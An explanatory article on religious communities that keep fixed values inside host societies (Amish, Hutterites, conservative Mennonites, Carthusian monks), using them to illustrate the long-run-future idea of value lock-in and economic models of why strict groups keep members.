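# Communities that keep fixed values inside open societies: Amish, Hutterites, conservative Mennonites and enclosed monasteries

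## What is a value enclave, and what does lock-in mean?

A value enclave is a community that deliberately keeps its own norms while living inside a larger society that does not share them. That larger society, including its state, is the enclave's host society. The best-known enclaves are the Amish farm settlements of Pennsylvania and Ohio. Other examples are the Hutterite colonies of the Canadian prairies, the Old Colony Mennonite villages of Mexico and Bolivia, and the enclosed monasteries of the Catholic Church, whose monks and nuns rarely leave the grounds. These communities have kept much the same norms for generations while the world around them changed a great deal. They have no armies, so they depend on toleration, meaning the host society's decision not to suppress them or force them to assimilate. They usually let members leave.

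Writers on the very long-run future use "lock-in" to mean that a society's values or other features have become more or less fixed. The enclaves are arguably the closest thing today to a small-scale example.

### The communities

The Amish, the Hutterites and the Mennonites all descend from the Anabaptists, a radical wing of the Protestant Reformation. In January 1525 Conrad Grebel, Felix Manz and Georg Blaurock met with some followers at Manz's house in Zurich and rebaptized each other, hence the name "Anabaptist". The city council had just made infant baptism compulsory. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline* explains that infant baptism also put the child into the state's records, making the child both a church member and a citizen. Grebel and his friends found no infant baptism in scripture and wanted a church of people who had chosen to belong to it. Many in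 authority feared anarchy, and by 1529 Anabaptism was a capital offense in the Holy Roman Empire (Hamm 2023, *Low German Mennonite Migration*).

The Amish broke away from other Mennonites in 1693. Jakob Ammann, a preacher in Alsace, complained that his fellow Mennonites followed fashion in dress, married outsiders and failed to shun expelled members. He excommunicated the congregations that rejected his call for greater separation. Amish families emigrated to North America in two waves, in the first halves of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The last Amish congregation in Europe merged with a Mennonite one in 1937. Each congregation lives by its own Ordnung, a mostly unwritten set of rules on dress, technology and conduct, and no central body governs the congregations.

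Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in 33 US states and three Canadian provinces in June 2026, 32 percent more than in 2017. The estimate includes children, who do not yet belong to the church, but excludes groups that drive cars, such as the Beachy Amish. A congregation that starts driving cars is therefore no longer counted, which explains some of the apparent constancy of "the Amish".

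The Hutterites formed in Moravia in 1528 around the sharing of possessions, on the model of the early church in the New Testament. Each colony owns its property in common, and its members eat together. But according to the University of Alberta's *The Hutterian Brethren*, two Hutterite communities in Russia dissolved in 1868 and returned to private ownership, and only one group, the Schmiedeleut, kept living communally. The tsarist government was pressing the colonies to assimilate, and in 1873 they sent two scouts to North America. Between 1874 and 1877 Hutterites founded three colonies in South Dakota, from which today's main groups (Dariusleut, Lehrerleut and Schmiedeleut) descend. Many Hutterites later moved to Canada because of anti-German hostility during the First World War.

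Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports that the first detailed census of the Hutterites found 58,392 people in 544 colonies, almost three in four of them in Canada. Researchers at Elizabethtown College tabulated it from a directory that the Hutterites published in 2024. To stay small, a colony nearing 150 people buys land elsewhere, and about half the group moves there. Older totals are less reliable. The Canadian Encyclopedia gives about 30,000 for 1995, while an estimate from typical colony size puts the 2009 population between 47,000 and 55,000. Both figures can be right only if the Hutterites grew by more than 3 percent a year, at a time when their birth rate had already fallen by more than half, so the 1995 figure is probably too low.

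The Old Colony Mennonites are named after Chortitza, the oldest Mennonite settlement in the Russian Empire. Their ancestors, who had earlier moved from the Low Countries to Prussia, founded it in 1789 in what is now Ukraine. In the 1870s a conservative part of the Chortitza group left for Manitoba. When Canadian provinces made English-language public schooling compulsory after the First World War, about 6,000 Old Colony Mennonites moved to northern Mexico in 1922, and from the 1960s others settled in Bolivia, as Janzen recounts in *Old Colony Mennonites (Latin America)*. They speak Low German at home, worship in standard German, and live in single-street villages with their own schools. Colonies have different rules on electricity, rubber tires and cars. The other large conservative branch is the Old Order Mennonites of the United States and Canada, who live much as the Amish do.

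Nobody has a reliable total for these Mennonites. The Mennonite World Conference, the main international body, counts 2.13 million people in churches of Anabaptist descent, but Christianity Today (2024) reports that Old Colony and Old Order groups do not organize with it and do not appear in its number. Country counts give a rough idea:

- In Mexico, census-takers who went door to door in two colonies and telephoned the rest arrived at 74,122 people, where the usual belief had been about 100,000, according to Anabaptist World's *Mexico colony census brings surprises*.
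- For Bolivia, Anabaptist World's *Keepers of the old ways* gives an estimate of 100,000 people, in at least 124 colonies.
- Giesbrecht (2024), in *Colombia and Peru*, puts the newest settlements at about 2,500 people in Peru and 1,100 in Colombia.

That makes somewhat under 180,000, not counting Belize, Paraguay, Argentina or the many families who went back to Canada. The Bolivian figure is somewhat doubtful because it is a round estimate, like the Mexican one that a count reduced by a quarter. It also covers all Low German Mennonites in the country, including colonies whose members own cellphones and drive cars.

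Enclosed monastic orders have older roots, in the Christian monasticism of late antiquity. The Carthusians, the strictest of the well-known Western orders, date from 1084, when Bruno of Cologne settled with a few companions in the Chartreuse mountains near Grenoble. A Carthusian monk spends most of the day alone in a small house with a walled garden and joins the others mainly for prayer in church. The order has a few hundred monks and nuns in some twenty houses. It raises no children, so every member comes from outside. Unlike the Anabaptist groups, it belongs to a large and powerful church that shares its creed and approves its statutes. A charterhouse in France or Spain is therefore an enclave within secular society but hardly one within Catholicism.

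### Membership as an adult decision

All these communities admit members through a formal act that a person performs on reaching adulthood or later. The Anabaptists wrote this into their first common statement, the Schleitheim Confession of 1527, which defined the church as a community of believers, separate from worldly society, that one joins voluntarily through baptism. (Michael Sattler, who led the meeting, had by most accounts been a monk himself.)

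Amish baptism is a vow of obedience, in which the candidate promises before the congregation to follow Christ's example as the Ordnung interprets it. Leaving the community breaks this promise only if the person has already been baptized, in which case they may face excommunication and then shunning. The Dordrecht Confession of 1632, which Amish candidates for baptism still study, forbids members to eat, drink or do business with a person whom the church has excommunicated. Amish congregations have disagreed about how strictly to apply this rule, particularly to members who transfer to a more liberal Amish church.

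Old Colony Mennonites require baptism before marriage, and candidates for baptism must show that they have memorized the catechism. Children spend much of their schooling on the catechism. A twenty-year-old deciding whether to be baptized has therefore been brought up to choose baptism, and often needs it for a planned wedding.

Monks and nuns join in stages by taking vows. In the Benedictine tradition, whose vows the Carthusians also follow, these are stability (remaining in the community), obedience, and conversion of life, which includes poverty and celibacy. A Carthusian candidate first lives in the house on trial, then spends two years as a novice and several more under temporary vows before taking perpetual vows, for which Catholic law sets a minimum age of 21. A monk has therefore usually lived as an adult in the outside world before learning monastic life, whereas a young Amish or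 Mennonite adult knows the community much better than the world outside it.

### Lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the most careful definition of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023). The paper examines whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) could keep a society's values fixed for millions of years. It defines a feature of the future as locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and is much less uncertain afterward, because far fewer outcomes still have more than a negligible probability.

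The probability in this definition is the one an extremely well-informed observer would give, after watching millions of civilizations like ours run their course but still being unable to foresee the weather or the exact DNA of future people. Human extinction counts as a lock-in, and so does a future in which groups of space colonists scatter in so many directions that nobody can ever coordinate them again. Lock-in isn't bad by definition, and the three authors think it might be good to make some things, such as basic human rights, predictably last.

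In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord says lock-in happens when key aspects of civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote this definition but decline to use it, because it requires specifying who might make the change and which options they have. That is hard to do for an agent whose makers designed it to dislike a certain change, because in one sense it could make the change at any time, yet it never will.

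An Amish congregation presents an everyday version of the same difficulty. Nothing physically stops its members from deciding next spring to allow cars, and the Beachy Amish did so in the 1920s. The ban is therefore hard to call locked in on Ord's wording. On the definition by Finnveden and his co-authors, lock-in depends instead on how confidently the well-informed observer would predict that members will keep the ban, compared with how confidently the same observer could have predicted this in 1900, when the question was still open.

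An acknowledged limitation of the definition is that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one's current opinions from the settled view of people who have thought for a long time and would still listen to a good argument. This is a large omission for religious communities, because critics and admirers of the Amish tend to disagree about exactly this distinction.

Lock-in can be global or local. Global value lock-in, as Forethought defines it, occurs when powerful actors might have adopted many different values before some moment, but after it they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The definition is meant for a condition that lasts at least millions of years. Local lock-in occurs when one community's values are fixed while others remain free to differ. The Amish, the Hutterites and the Latin American Mennonites in the counts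 above total roughly 660,000 people, fewer than one in ten thousand of the world's population, and none of them is a powerful actor. If their values never changed again, the future of everyone else would be about as open as before. Their five centuries are also very short compared with millions of years, so the enclaves can be evidence about how values hold from one generation to the next, but hardly about anything longer.

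### Four things that unsettle a stable order

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also identify four causes of instability in the governments of sovereign states, though they do not claim that the list is complete or that the causes never overlap. They argue that past instability is weak evidence against future stability, since AI systems that neither age nor defect might remove most of these causes. Each cause has a rough counterpart in an enclave.

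| Source of instability | Example for a state, from Forethought | Counterpart for an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | The host state withdraws toleration, for instance by drafting the men or taking over the schools |
| Aging and death | A leader dies and the successor has other views | Each generation dies out, and its children must decide for themselves whether to join |
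| Technological or social change | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Cars, electricity and smartphones bring outside habits within reach |
| Internal rebellion | A coup or revolution topples the government | Members fall out over the rules and a faction breaks away |

Foreign intervention applies most directly to enclaves. Hamm describes a cycle in which states grant Mennonites privileges in return for settling a contested frontier and often revoke them once the frontier is secure. A subtler form is the example of other societies. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Forethought cites, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier societies elsewhere. Many Amish have a closer view than Soviet officials did, since they see their host society every day.

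Aging probably matters more to an enclave than to a state, because an enclave has to win over each new generation, and its generations are large. In Manitoba Colony, the largest of the colonies in Mexico for which Anabaptist World gives a count, about 62 percent of the 17,212 residents were 20 or younger, so most had only recently reached the age of choosing or had not reached it yet. Experts disagree about how much aging affects governments. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist powers, while an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

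Technology is the source that conservative groups themselves talk about most. Johan Bueckert, a settler whom Giesbrecht interviewed in the Peruvian Amazon, said that young people in the older colonies carried smartphones, mostly hidden from their parents, and that many families hoped to protect their children better somewhere more remote. Cheap land also drew them.

Rebellion fits these communities worst. An Amish church has hardly any government to seize, so a faction that loses an argument usually forms its own church. The Swartzentruber Amish left in the 1910s because they wanted stricter shunning, and the Beachy Amish left in 1927 because they wanted less strict shunning. The Hutterite Schmiedeleut divided in 1992. After such a split, both groups may be more uniform than the original group was, which is generally not the case after a coup.

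Members of an enclave can also leave, a threat the table omits because it seldom destroys states. An enclave whose young adults all declined to join would be gone within a lifetime, and no modern host state would force them to stay. The law on this point has practical effects even in remote places. Campo Chihuahua, a liberal Mennonite colony in Bolivia, takes in young people who leave stricter colonies, and angry parents accuse it of forcing them to stay and work. It now has minors sign a statement that they are there voluntarily. Anabaptist World reports that the colony will call the Bolivian authorities if necessary, especially when parents try to remove adult children by force.

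Any adult in the strict communities is legally free to leave at any time, yet the communities look locked in because an outsider could predict their rules decades ahead. Among the Amish, at least 85 percent of children still join the church, according to Elizabethtown College.

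## How much have these communities really stayed the same?

The Old Order Amish, the traditionalist main body of the Amish, still drive buggies as they did in 1926, but a much smaller share of the men now farm. It therefore helps to separate three layers of community life. Core beliefs are what a member professes on joining. Rules are what the community enforces, such as an Ordnung or the statutes of a monastic order. Daily practice is how people earn a living, travel and talk to each other, much of which no rule covers.

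Amish beliefs have changed the least. The Dordrecht Confession of 1632 is still their statement of faith, and every congregation sings from the *Ausbund*, a hymnbook first printed in 1564. But Amish groups that use the same confession disagree about its meaning. The New Order Amish, who formed their own group in 1966, teach that believers can be assured of salvation. Most other Amish hold that only God can know who is saved, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project.

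### How an Amish congregation changes a rule

Members of each church district (a single congregation) review their rules twice a year. A new technology typically goes through these steps:

1. Some members start using it. The Ordnung covers old temptations thoroughly and new ones hardly at all, so people have room to experiment. They have the most room at work. The historian Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, describes schools as the most restricted places, then homes, with distant building sites the least restricted.
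2. The ministers wait. The bishop largely controls what comes to a vote, so he can stall a change or quietly let it spread. According to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung*, leaders may also allow a device for a time, or watch what it does to another district first.
3. Members discuss it informally, with an eye on neighboring districts. Districts with similar rules are "in fellowship", which means that they exchange preachers and their members may marry each other, so a district that changes alone puts these ties at risk.
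4. Two weeks before the spring and fall communion, baptized members hold a council service and go over the Ordnung. The burden of proof is on change. Communion cannot take place unless the members are in harmony, which presumably gives a determined minority some power to block.
5. The new position becomes part of the Ordnung, or the people who pushed the boundary have to put the thing away.

Accounts differ on who makes decisions in Amish churches. Nolt writes that bishops cannot make decisions for the church and that every baptized man and woman has an equal vote. But an Amishman from northern Indiana, quoted in Amish America's *How do Amish review the unwritten Ordnung*, said that the bishop recites the guidelines from memory and that the ministers settle disputes among themselves. Practice probably varies by district, and a formal vote may often confirm what the ministers have already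 worked out.

Churches can also both loosen and tighten their rules. In a comment on the same article, a man whose son belonged to the Amish church at Belle Center reported that it had banned spinners for drying laundry and later allowed them. He said it had also allowed small lawn tractors for hauling, then made families sell them after too many appeared on the road.

### The telephone in Lancaster County

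The telephone is a good example because the Amish have argued about it for more than a century. Between 1898 and 1912, promoters developed fourteen telephone companies in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania (Zimmerman Umble 2003, *Sinful Network or Divine Service*). Farmers also strung private lines along fence posts, linking four to six households, and some Amish families had telephones at home.

*Shunning The Telephone*, in Invention & Technology, includes an Old Order man's account of a quarrel among Amish women around 1910. Two of them were gossiping on a shared telephone line about a third, who had picked up her receiver and heard them. The quarrel came before the church, and the bishops and ministers concluded that if people used telephones that way, they had better not have them. The article adds that the church lost a fifth of its members in the resulting division. Those who left mostly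 blamed the church's strict shunning. Even the Old Order man supposed that there were other issues besides the telephone, so it may only have triggered a split over an older disagreement.

The ban covered telephones in the home. Families soon put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes, and business owners later moved telephones closer to their shops. In the early 1990s Amish builders started using cell phones on sites without landlines. Nolt thinks acceptance would probably have kept growing if phones had not acquired cameras, texting and then the internet, which the Amish had already rejected. By 2015, members of some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania had replaced their cell phones with a box that carries calls over the cellular network to an ordinary cordless handset, with no texting, video or data. The handset could more easily end up in the house, but it was too big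 to hide.

The Amish rule on telephones has changed several times, but the reasons for it have hardly changed. Members want calls kept out of family life and visible to other people. The same reasons can lead to different rules. The Old Order Mennonites of Lancaster County shared the Amish suspicion of the telephone, but in 1907 their bishop, Jonas Martin, let lay members have one and banned it only for clergy, after his eldest and most conservative deacon begged him not to split the church.

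Amish churches have reached different decisions about electric bicycles. In the Holmes County area of Ohio, about 65 percent of some 300 districts allowed them by 2023, according to Ideastream Public Media's *Amish people are riding eBikes in Holmes and Wayne counties* (2023). Some churches debated for a year and a half, and members were riding by the day after the decision. Solar panels could already supply the electricity, so the debate was about whether faster travel would keep families apart. One Amish salesman argued the reverse, since his e-bike cut 45 minutes from his commute.

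### From farms to wages

Daily practice has changed much more than the rules. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, used directories of the Geauga settlement in northeast Ohio to compare the occupations of male household heads at two points twenty years apart.

| Occupation | Share in 1973 | Share in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and lumber | 29.8% | 33.7% |
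| Construction | 18.4% | 26.4% |
| Farming | 31.1% | 16.8% |
| Other | 8.6% | 14.4% |
| Shop | 12.0% | 8.7% |

The number of farmers hardly changed, from 260 to 269, which suggests that by 1973 the settlement had about as many farms as its land could support. An Amish farmer needs 40 to 60 acres, while a wage laborer needs only two to four to graze the family's horses. Growing families could therefore stay near their relatives if the men took wage jobs, and most did.

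Factory work was once grounds for excommunication. Greksa and Korbin regard the change as a successful adaptation. When men with unusual occupations were excluded, the children of wage laborers were no more likely to leave the church than the children of farmers. The figures come from a single settlement and are more than thirty years old. Still, they show that the church gave up a serious rule within living memory, one that bore directly on separation from the world.

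### Sorting and survivorship bias

Today's Old Order Amish descend from people who stayed on the traditional side each time their church divided over change. Ammann's followers were the stricter party in the 1693 split. Amish ministers in America held meetings from 1862 to 1878 to preserve unity but failed, and the traditionalists withdrew and became the Old Order. By most accounts they were the minority, perhaps a third of American Amish. Most of the more progressive congregations, the "Amish Mennonites", formed regional conferences that later merged with the Mennonite Church. In Europe no comparable traditionalist body broke away, and the remaining Amish congregations gradually rejoined the Mennonites until none was left.

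The Amish divided further in the twentieth century. Disputes over shunning led both the strict Swartzentruber Amish and the lenient Beachy Amish to leave the Old Order, and the Beachy Amish had cars and electricity within a year. The New Order allows tractors in the field but still forbids members to own cars.

A less visible change came between these splits. *The Amish "Mission Movement" and the Reformulation of Amish Identity* (Nolt, 2001) describes how Amish men returned from alternative service in the Second World War with an interest in evangelism. The first mission conference, on an Iowa farm in August 1950, drew 100 to 175 people a day. For about a decade, some Old Order members attended college, distributed tracts and paid for full-time missionaries. By the early 1960s most of the activists had moved to Mennonite churches or toward the Beachy Amish, and those who remained often became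 more inward-looking. The church had been arguing about its purpose in 1955, but a visitor in 1965 might have thought it had never considered missions. Nolt concludes that the present meaning of "Old Order" owes at least as much to the 1950s as to the 1850s.

Judging how much the Amish have changed by looking only at congregations that are still Amish is survivorship bias. If one in five remaining congregations gave up the buggy and left the Amish in each generation, about a third of the original congregations would remain after five generations (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), and none of those would ever have given up the buggy. Someone who looked only at them would badly underestimate how often congregations change. Population counts add to the problem because they leave out churches that have taken up cars.

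The constancy can be real despite the bias, because each split takes the people most willing to change out of the church. Those who stay should therefore resist change better than the original group did. To separate this effect from luck, a historian would have to trace every Amish congregation that existed in 1860, whatever name it later took.

Scholars also disagree about how far the surviving communities have drifted apart. Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt count more than forty Amish affiliations in 2012, up from three or four around 1900. They define an affiliation as two or more districts with similar rules and at least twenty years of shared history. Petrovich (2017), in *More Than Forty Amish Affiliations*, instead groups districts that are in fellowship and share discipline, and finds six major affiliations and a handful of outliers. He points out that at least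 fifteen of the forty groups date from before 1900 in Kraybill, Johnson-Weiner and Nolt's own table, so much of the apparent increase comes from a change of definition. Petrovich's count is the better guide to how far the norms have diverged, because a different style of buggy that troubles none of the churches involved is hardly a change in values.

### Hutterites: losing the central rule and restoring it

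Shared property distinguishes Hutterites from other Anabaptists, yet they have lost the practice more than once. After their expulsion from Moravia in 1622, the survivors lived mainly in Hungary and Transylvania, and by the end of the century they had gone back to private households. In the 1750s the Habsburg authorities deported Lutherans from Carinthia to Transylvania, where some of them met the last few Hutterites, read their books and joined them. This mixed group restored communal living in the early 1760s and later fled to the Russian Empire, where it divided its property again in 1819. In 1859 Michael Waldner, a blacksmith who reported visions about communal living, led another restoration. His followers became the Schmiedeleut, the "smith's people". Darius Walter restored communal living in a second group in 1860, and the Dariusleut descend from it. The ancestors of the Lehrerleut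 took up communal life only in 1877, in South Dakota.

The written sources seem to have mattered a great deal. Hutterites had a long chronicle of their own history, a doctrinal account by the sixteenth-century leader Peter Riedemann, and handwritten seventeenth-century sermons that preachers still read aloud. People who had never lived in a colony could learn from these how one worked and why Hutterites believed God wanted it. Living memory helped too. The Carinthians met a few old members of the church, and some people alive in 1859 had been young before the division of 1819. The Amish Ordnung is unwritten, so a district that lost it would have to relearn it from its neighbors.

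Texts and memories were not enough by themselves to preserve the Hutterite way of life. Of the roughly 1,200 Hutterites who came to North America in the 1870s, about two-thirds took up individual farms, although they had inherited the same books as those who settled in communal colonies. Most of their descendants eventually joined Mennonite churches.

### Monks: reform and the Carthusian exception

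Benedictine monasticism has gone through a similar cycle many times. The sixth-century Rule of Benedict stayed the same while monasteries accumulated land, servants and comforts, until a group of monks tried to follow it again. The abbey of Cluny began as such a reform in 910. In 1098, monks who wanted a poorer and simpler life founded the abbey of Cîteaux, which grew into the Cistercian order. Five and a half centuries later, Armand-Jean de Rancé thought the Cistercians themselves too comfortable and imposed a harsher regime at La Trappe, which gave the Trappists their name. Reformers often ended up forming a new order alongside the old one, much as Amish factions form new groups.

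The Carthusians say they have never needed reform, and a Latin saying describes the order as "never reformed because never deformed". There is a good deal of truth in this. The monks still keep to their solitude, rise to pray in the middle of the night and eat no meat. Visitors from the order also regularly inspect its small houses and correct lapses before a major reform is necessary.

But the Carthusians have rewritten their rules repeatedly. Guigo, an early prior, set down their customs in the 1120s. The order issued revised collections in the thirteenth, fourteenth and sixteenth centuries, and renewed its statutes after the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s. The monks of the Grande Chartreuse lived largely off their flocks in Guigo's time and now live partly off sales of a well-known liqueur. The order has also shrunk from nearly 200 houses around 1500 to about twenty today. Survivorship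 bias is probably weaker here than among the Amish, because Protestant rulers, the Habsburg emperor and the French revolutionaries closed many of the lost houses whether or not their monks were lax.

### What is nearly fixed

In all three cases, a small core of belief, usually written down, has stayed nearly fixed, along with a few rules that mark the boundary with outsiders. For the Old Order Amish, these include adult baptism, the refusal to use force, and the ban on owning cars. Most other rules change in a controlled way. The Indiana Amishman quoted by Amish America said that his people have generally been modernizing, usually about 10 to 30 years behind the rest of America. That can't be right for cars, but it describes telephones and power tools fairly well in the less strict churches. The Hutterites are a partial exception even for the core, because they gave up their most important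 boundary rule and needed outsiders' help to restore it.

In 1910, the well-informed observer in Forethought's definition of lock-in might have confidently predicted that the Lancaster Amish would still baptize adults and keep horses in 2026, but would have had little idea whether an Amish carpenter would be allowed to carry a phone to work.

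## What keeps members committed from one generation to the next?

In the early 1990s the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that strict religious groups hold together in large part because they demand so much of their members. An Amish congregation, for example, requires its members to dress plainly and go without a car or a high school education, even though these rules seem to make it harder to win over each new generation.

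### Why costly rules can help a group

Members of a religious group jointly produce much of what they enjoy, such as singing, company and help after a fire. Someone who takes the help and skips the work is a free rider. *Religious Clubs* (Carvalho, 2018) gives the example of a utopian community that students ran in San Francisco's Haight-Ashbury district in the summer of 1967, with free food, clothing and medical care. When the students came back a year later, many other people came only for the free food and rent, and the movement collapsed.

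A church cannot easily measure sincerity, but it can demand something visible and inconvenient. *Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) showed that perfectly rational members may gain from such demands. The demands discourage people who care little about the group from joining, which economists call screening. They also leave members with fewer attractive things to do elsewhere, so members put more time into the group, which economists call substitution.

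A simplified version of the model fits on one line:

benefit to a member = R − (s × x)

Here R is the average number of hours a week that members give to the group, s is the strictness of its rules, and x is how much those rules bother a given member. Because R is an average, each person's benefit depends on how much everyone else takes part. Iannaccone's own version also lets members choose their hours, so it covers substitution as well as screening.

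Suppose a group has 100 members. Fifty are devoted, give 10 hours a week and are hardly bothered by the rules (x = 1). Thirty are moderate, give 6 hours and are bothered a little more (x = 1.4). Twenty are half-committed, give 1 hour and are bothered a lot (x = 4). Each member could get a benefit of 5 outside the group and leaves if membership is worth less than that.

| Strictness (s) | Members who stay | Average hours (R) | Benefit to a devoted member | Benefit to a moderate member |
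|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 80 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 80 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 50 | 10.0 | 6.0 | (left) |

At strictness 1, a half-committed member would get 7 − 4 = 3, so all twenty leave. Average participation rises to 8.5 hours, and everyone who remains is better off than with no rules, despite having to follow them. Strictness 2 drives nobody else away, so the additional rules only burden members. Moderates start leaving at around strictness 3. By strictness 4 only the devoted remain, and they are worse off than with no rules. The formula also ignores size, and fifty people may be too few to run a school or to find husbands and wives for their children.

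A group does best when its rules are just demanding enough to put off free riders. The anthropologist Sosis (2003) built a related model to work out how demanding a ritual has to be for this. Carvalho describes a similar trade-off for groups that want to pass on an unpopular belief. If they ask for too little participation, members drift back to mainstream opinion, and if they ask for too much, nobody joins. The more members dislike the mainstream view, the more the group can ask of them.

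Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, points out that the basic model explains extreme sacrifice much better than moderate sacrifice, although moderately demanding churches are common. The numbers above give a moderate optimum only because of how much each type minds the rules. If the devoted didn't mind them at all, strictness 4 would suit them best.

### Tests on communes

Communes are a good test of the theory because a commune fails if its members will not work for the common good. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) used historical records to compare the demands that 83 nineteenth-century American communes made on their members with how long each commune lasted. These demands included giving up certain foods, abstaining from sex and cutting ties with outsiders, according to Patheos' *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail* (2009).

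Religious communes lasted longer than secular ones, which were up to four times more likely to break up in any given year, according to a report in The Economist that the blog Overcoming Bias quotes. Religious communes that demanded more sacrifices of their members survived longer, but the number of sacrifices made no such difference among secular communes.

The secular result is hard for Iannaccone's model to explain, because the model assumes no special religious motive. If demanding rules worked only by deterring free riders, they should have helped socialists as much as Shakers. Sosis concluded that the rules also need a belief behind them. In *Strict vs. Lax Churches*, Wright (2008) reports a similar objection to Iannaccone from the Christian writer Albert Mohler. Mohler says that evangelicals accept serious social disadvantages because they think the Gospel is true, and that rational-choice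 theory therefore explains very little about them.

A laboratory experiment gives some support to the view that sacrifice can screen out free riders even without religious meaning. Iannaccone and three colleagues had people play a game in which each player divided money between a private account and a common pot that benefited the whole group. Players could choose to join a group that paid a lower return on private money. The experimenters explained on Oxford University Press's blog (2013) that they wanted a setting without ideology, unusual tastes or intense personal contact. Free riders tended to avoid the groups that required a sacrifice, and the people who joined them ended up better off. So sacrifice alone can sort people, at least among strangers during one laboratory session, though holding a commune together for decades probably takes more.

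The finding that religious communes last longer is also less secure than it looks. Older studies mostly compared simple survival rates. One, covering 143 communes between 1776 and 1900, found that 63 percent of the religious communes lasted ten years, compared with 17 percent of the secular ones. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) took 454 modern American communes from a 1995 directory and checked which still existed in 2000. After controlling for size, age, land ownership, rural location, income sharing, joining fees, shared meals and leadership, it found that religion had no significant direct effect. Communes were more likely to survive if they were larger, were older or owned their land.

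This study doesn't refute Sosis and Bressler. Five years is a short time, and if religion had already helped some communes reach old age by 1995, that benefit would appear in the statistics as an effect of age. The directory also leaves out Hutterite colonies and traditional monasteries, which are among the most durable communes in the country. Still, the result suggests that some of the apparent effect of faith comes from owning a farm.

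None of these studies looks directly at what happens between parents and children. Most communes recruit adults, while the Amish have almost no converts, as Choy (2016) explains in *Religion and the Family*, and grow through large families, so they can only screen their own children.

### Equal sharing and the most productive members

The Israeli kibbutzim are a closer comparison, since they raised their own children. Most were secular, and for decades they shared income more or less equally. The economic historian Ran Abramitzky studied how this sharing gives the most productive members the strongest reason to leave, because they could earn a lot outside and subsidize the others by staying. The other members therefore have a reason to make leaving expensive.

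Common property is one way to keep members committed, because a member who leaves a rich kibbutz gives up a share of its wealth. Abramitzky found that kibbutzim with more common wealth lost fewer members and kept more equal sharing after the financial crisis of the 1980s, when many others introduced unequal pay. He also found that ideology helped.

Hutterites face the same incentives in a stronger form. A skilled mechanic gets no more from the colony than anyone else does, and owns nothing that he could take with him. The rule against individual property therefore gives able members a reason to leave but also makes leaving harder. Religion is a plausible reason why the colonies did not fall apart in the way many kibbutzim did, but colonies also differ from kibbutzim in language, schooling and contact with cities, so comparing the two cannot show whether religion made the difference.

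### Amish rules as help for parents

James Choy, an economist at the University of Warwick, explains Amish rules as a solution to a problem within families. Parents want their grown children to look after them, and would like to leave them money or land in return. They could threaten to leave nothing to a child who neglects them, but the child knows that loving parents would probably not carry out the threat.

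The neighbors could be tougher, but they can't see how much care each child gives. They can see whether a child has left the church. In Choy's model, then, the community does two things:

- It forbids high school, cars and many labor-saving tools for everyone. This lowers what grown children can earn, so those who stay spend less time on paid work and more time on their parents.
- It puts pressure on parents to disinherit children who leave, which parents would find hard to do by themselves.

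Poor parents have little to pass on, so their threat of disinheritance is weak. In some Amish communities, all the parents therefore also agree to shun any child who leaves the community, a penalty that requires no wealth.

Choy draws on earlier accounts by anthropologists and sociologists, and on a directory of nearly the whole Amish population of the Holmes County settlement in Ohio. He finds that some children want to leave while their parents want them to stay, that the community punishes those who leave, and that parents have trouble punishing their own children without the community's backing. He also compares the Amish with groups that hold similar beliefs but whose parents depend less on their children for care. Those groups have rules that weaken family ties. The Hutterites fit this pattern, since the colony supports its old people and families do not eat separately.

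Choy and Iannaccone differ on who gains from strict rules. In Iannaccone's model the rules push people toward activities that benefit the whole congregation, and strict groups should appeal most to the poor, who give up less by joining. In Choy's model parents benefit, and children of richer parents should be more likely to stay because they have more to inherit. Choy also thinks the arrangement is wasteful, because the rules reduce the wages of all young adults, including those who would have cared for their parents anyway. A family that could sign a binding contract for that care would do better without the rules.

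Wealth probably matters less than Choy's model implies. Geauga farmers usually have more land to pass on than laborers, yet Greksa and Korbin found that farmers kept no more of their children in the church than laborers did. This is only weak evidence against Choy, because laborers may have had savings or houses to leave instead. The part of the model about care seems sounder, since the Amish are exempt from Social Security and usually refuse government aid, so parents depend on their children and neighbors in old age.

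Few Amish parents would describe their own rules this way, but the model could still be correct, because rules can have useful effects that nobody intended. Unintended effects would not explain why members obey, however. Explaining that requires looking at how children grow up.

### Schools, language and marriage

In their 1971 study *Children in Amish Society*, Hostetler and Huntington describe a typical Amish school. One teacher taught twenty-six children in eight grades in a single room. The curriculum resembled that of the nearby public school but left out science, and the school year fitted around planting and harvest. The older pupils had until Friday to memorize a poem they were copying out, about living for the people who love you and the task God has given you.

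Amish schooling ends with the eighth grade, at about age 14. A church may censure parents who send a child further, and before the Supreme Court allowed the practice in 1972, some parents went to jail for refusing to do so. Leaving school early keeps teenagers away from non-Amish classmates in the years just before they decide about baptism, and they spend those years working beside adult members. It also closes off most well-paid professions, so Choy's argument about wages applies here.

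Amish schools are partly a response to outside pressure. When school districts closed small rural schools and sent children to large consolidated ones, Amish parents built their own schools or moved away. This fits a result from Carvalho's model of veiling among Muslim women. If a state bans an outward practice that parents use to keep a child in the community, parents may put more effort into religious education, and the next generation may turn out more religious than it would have without the ban.

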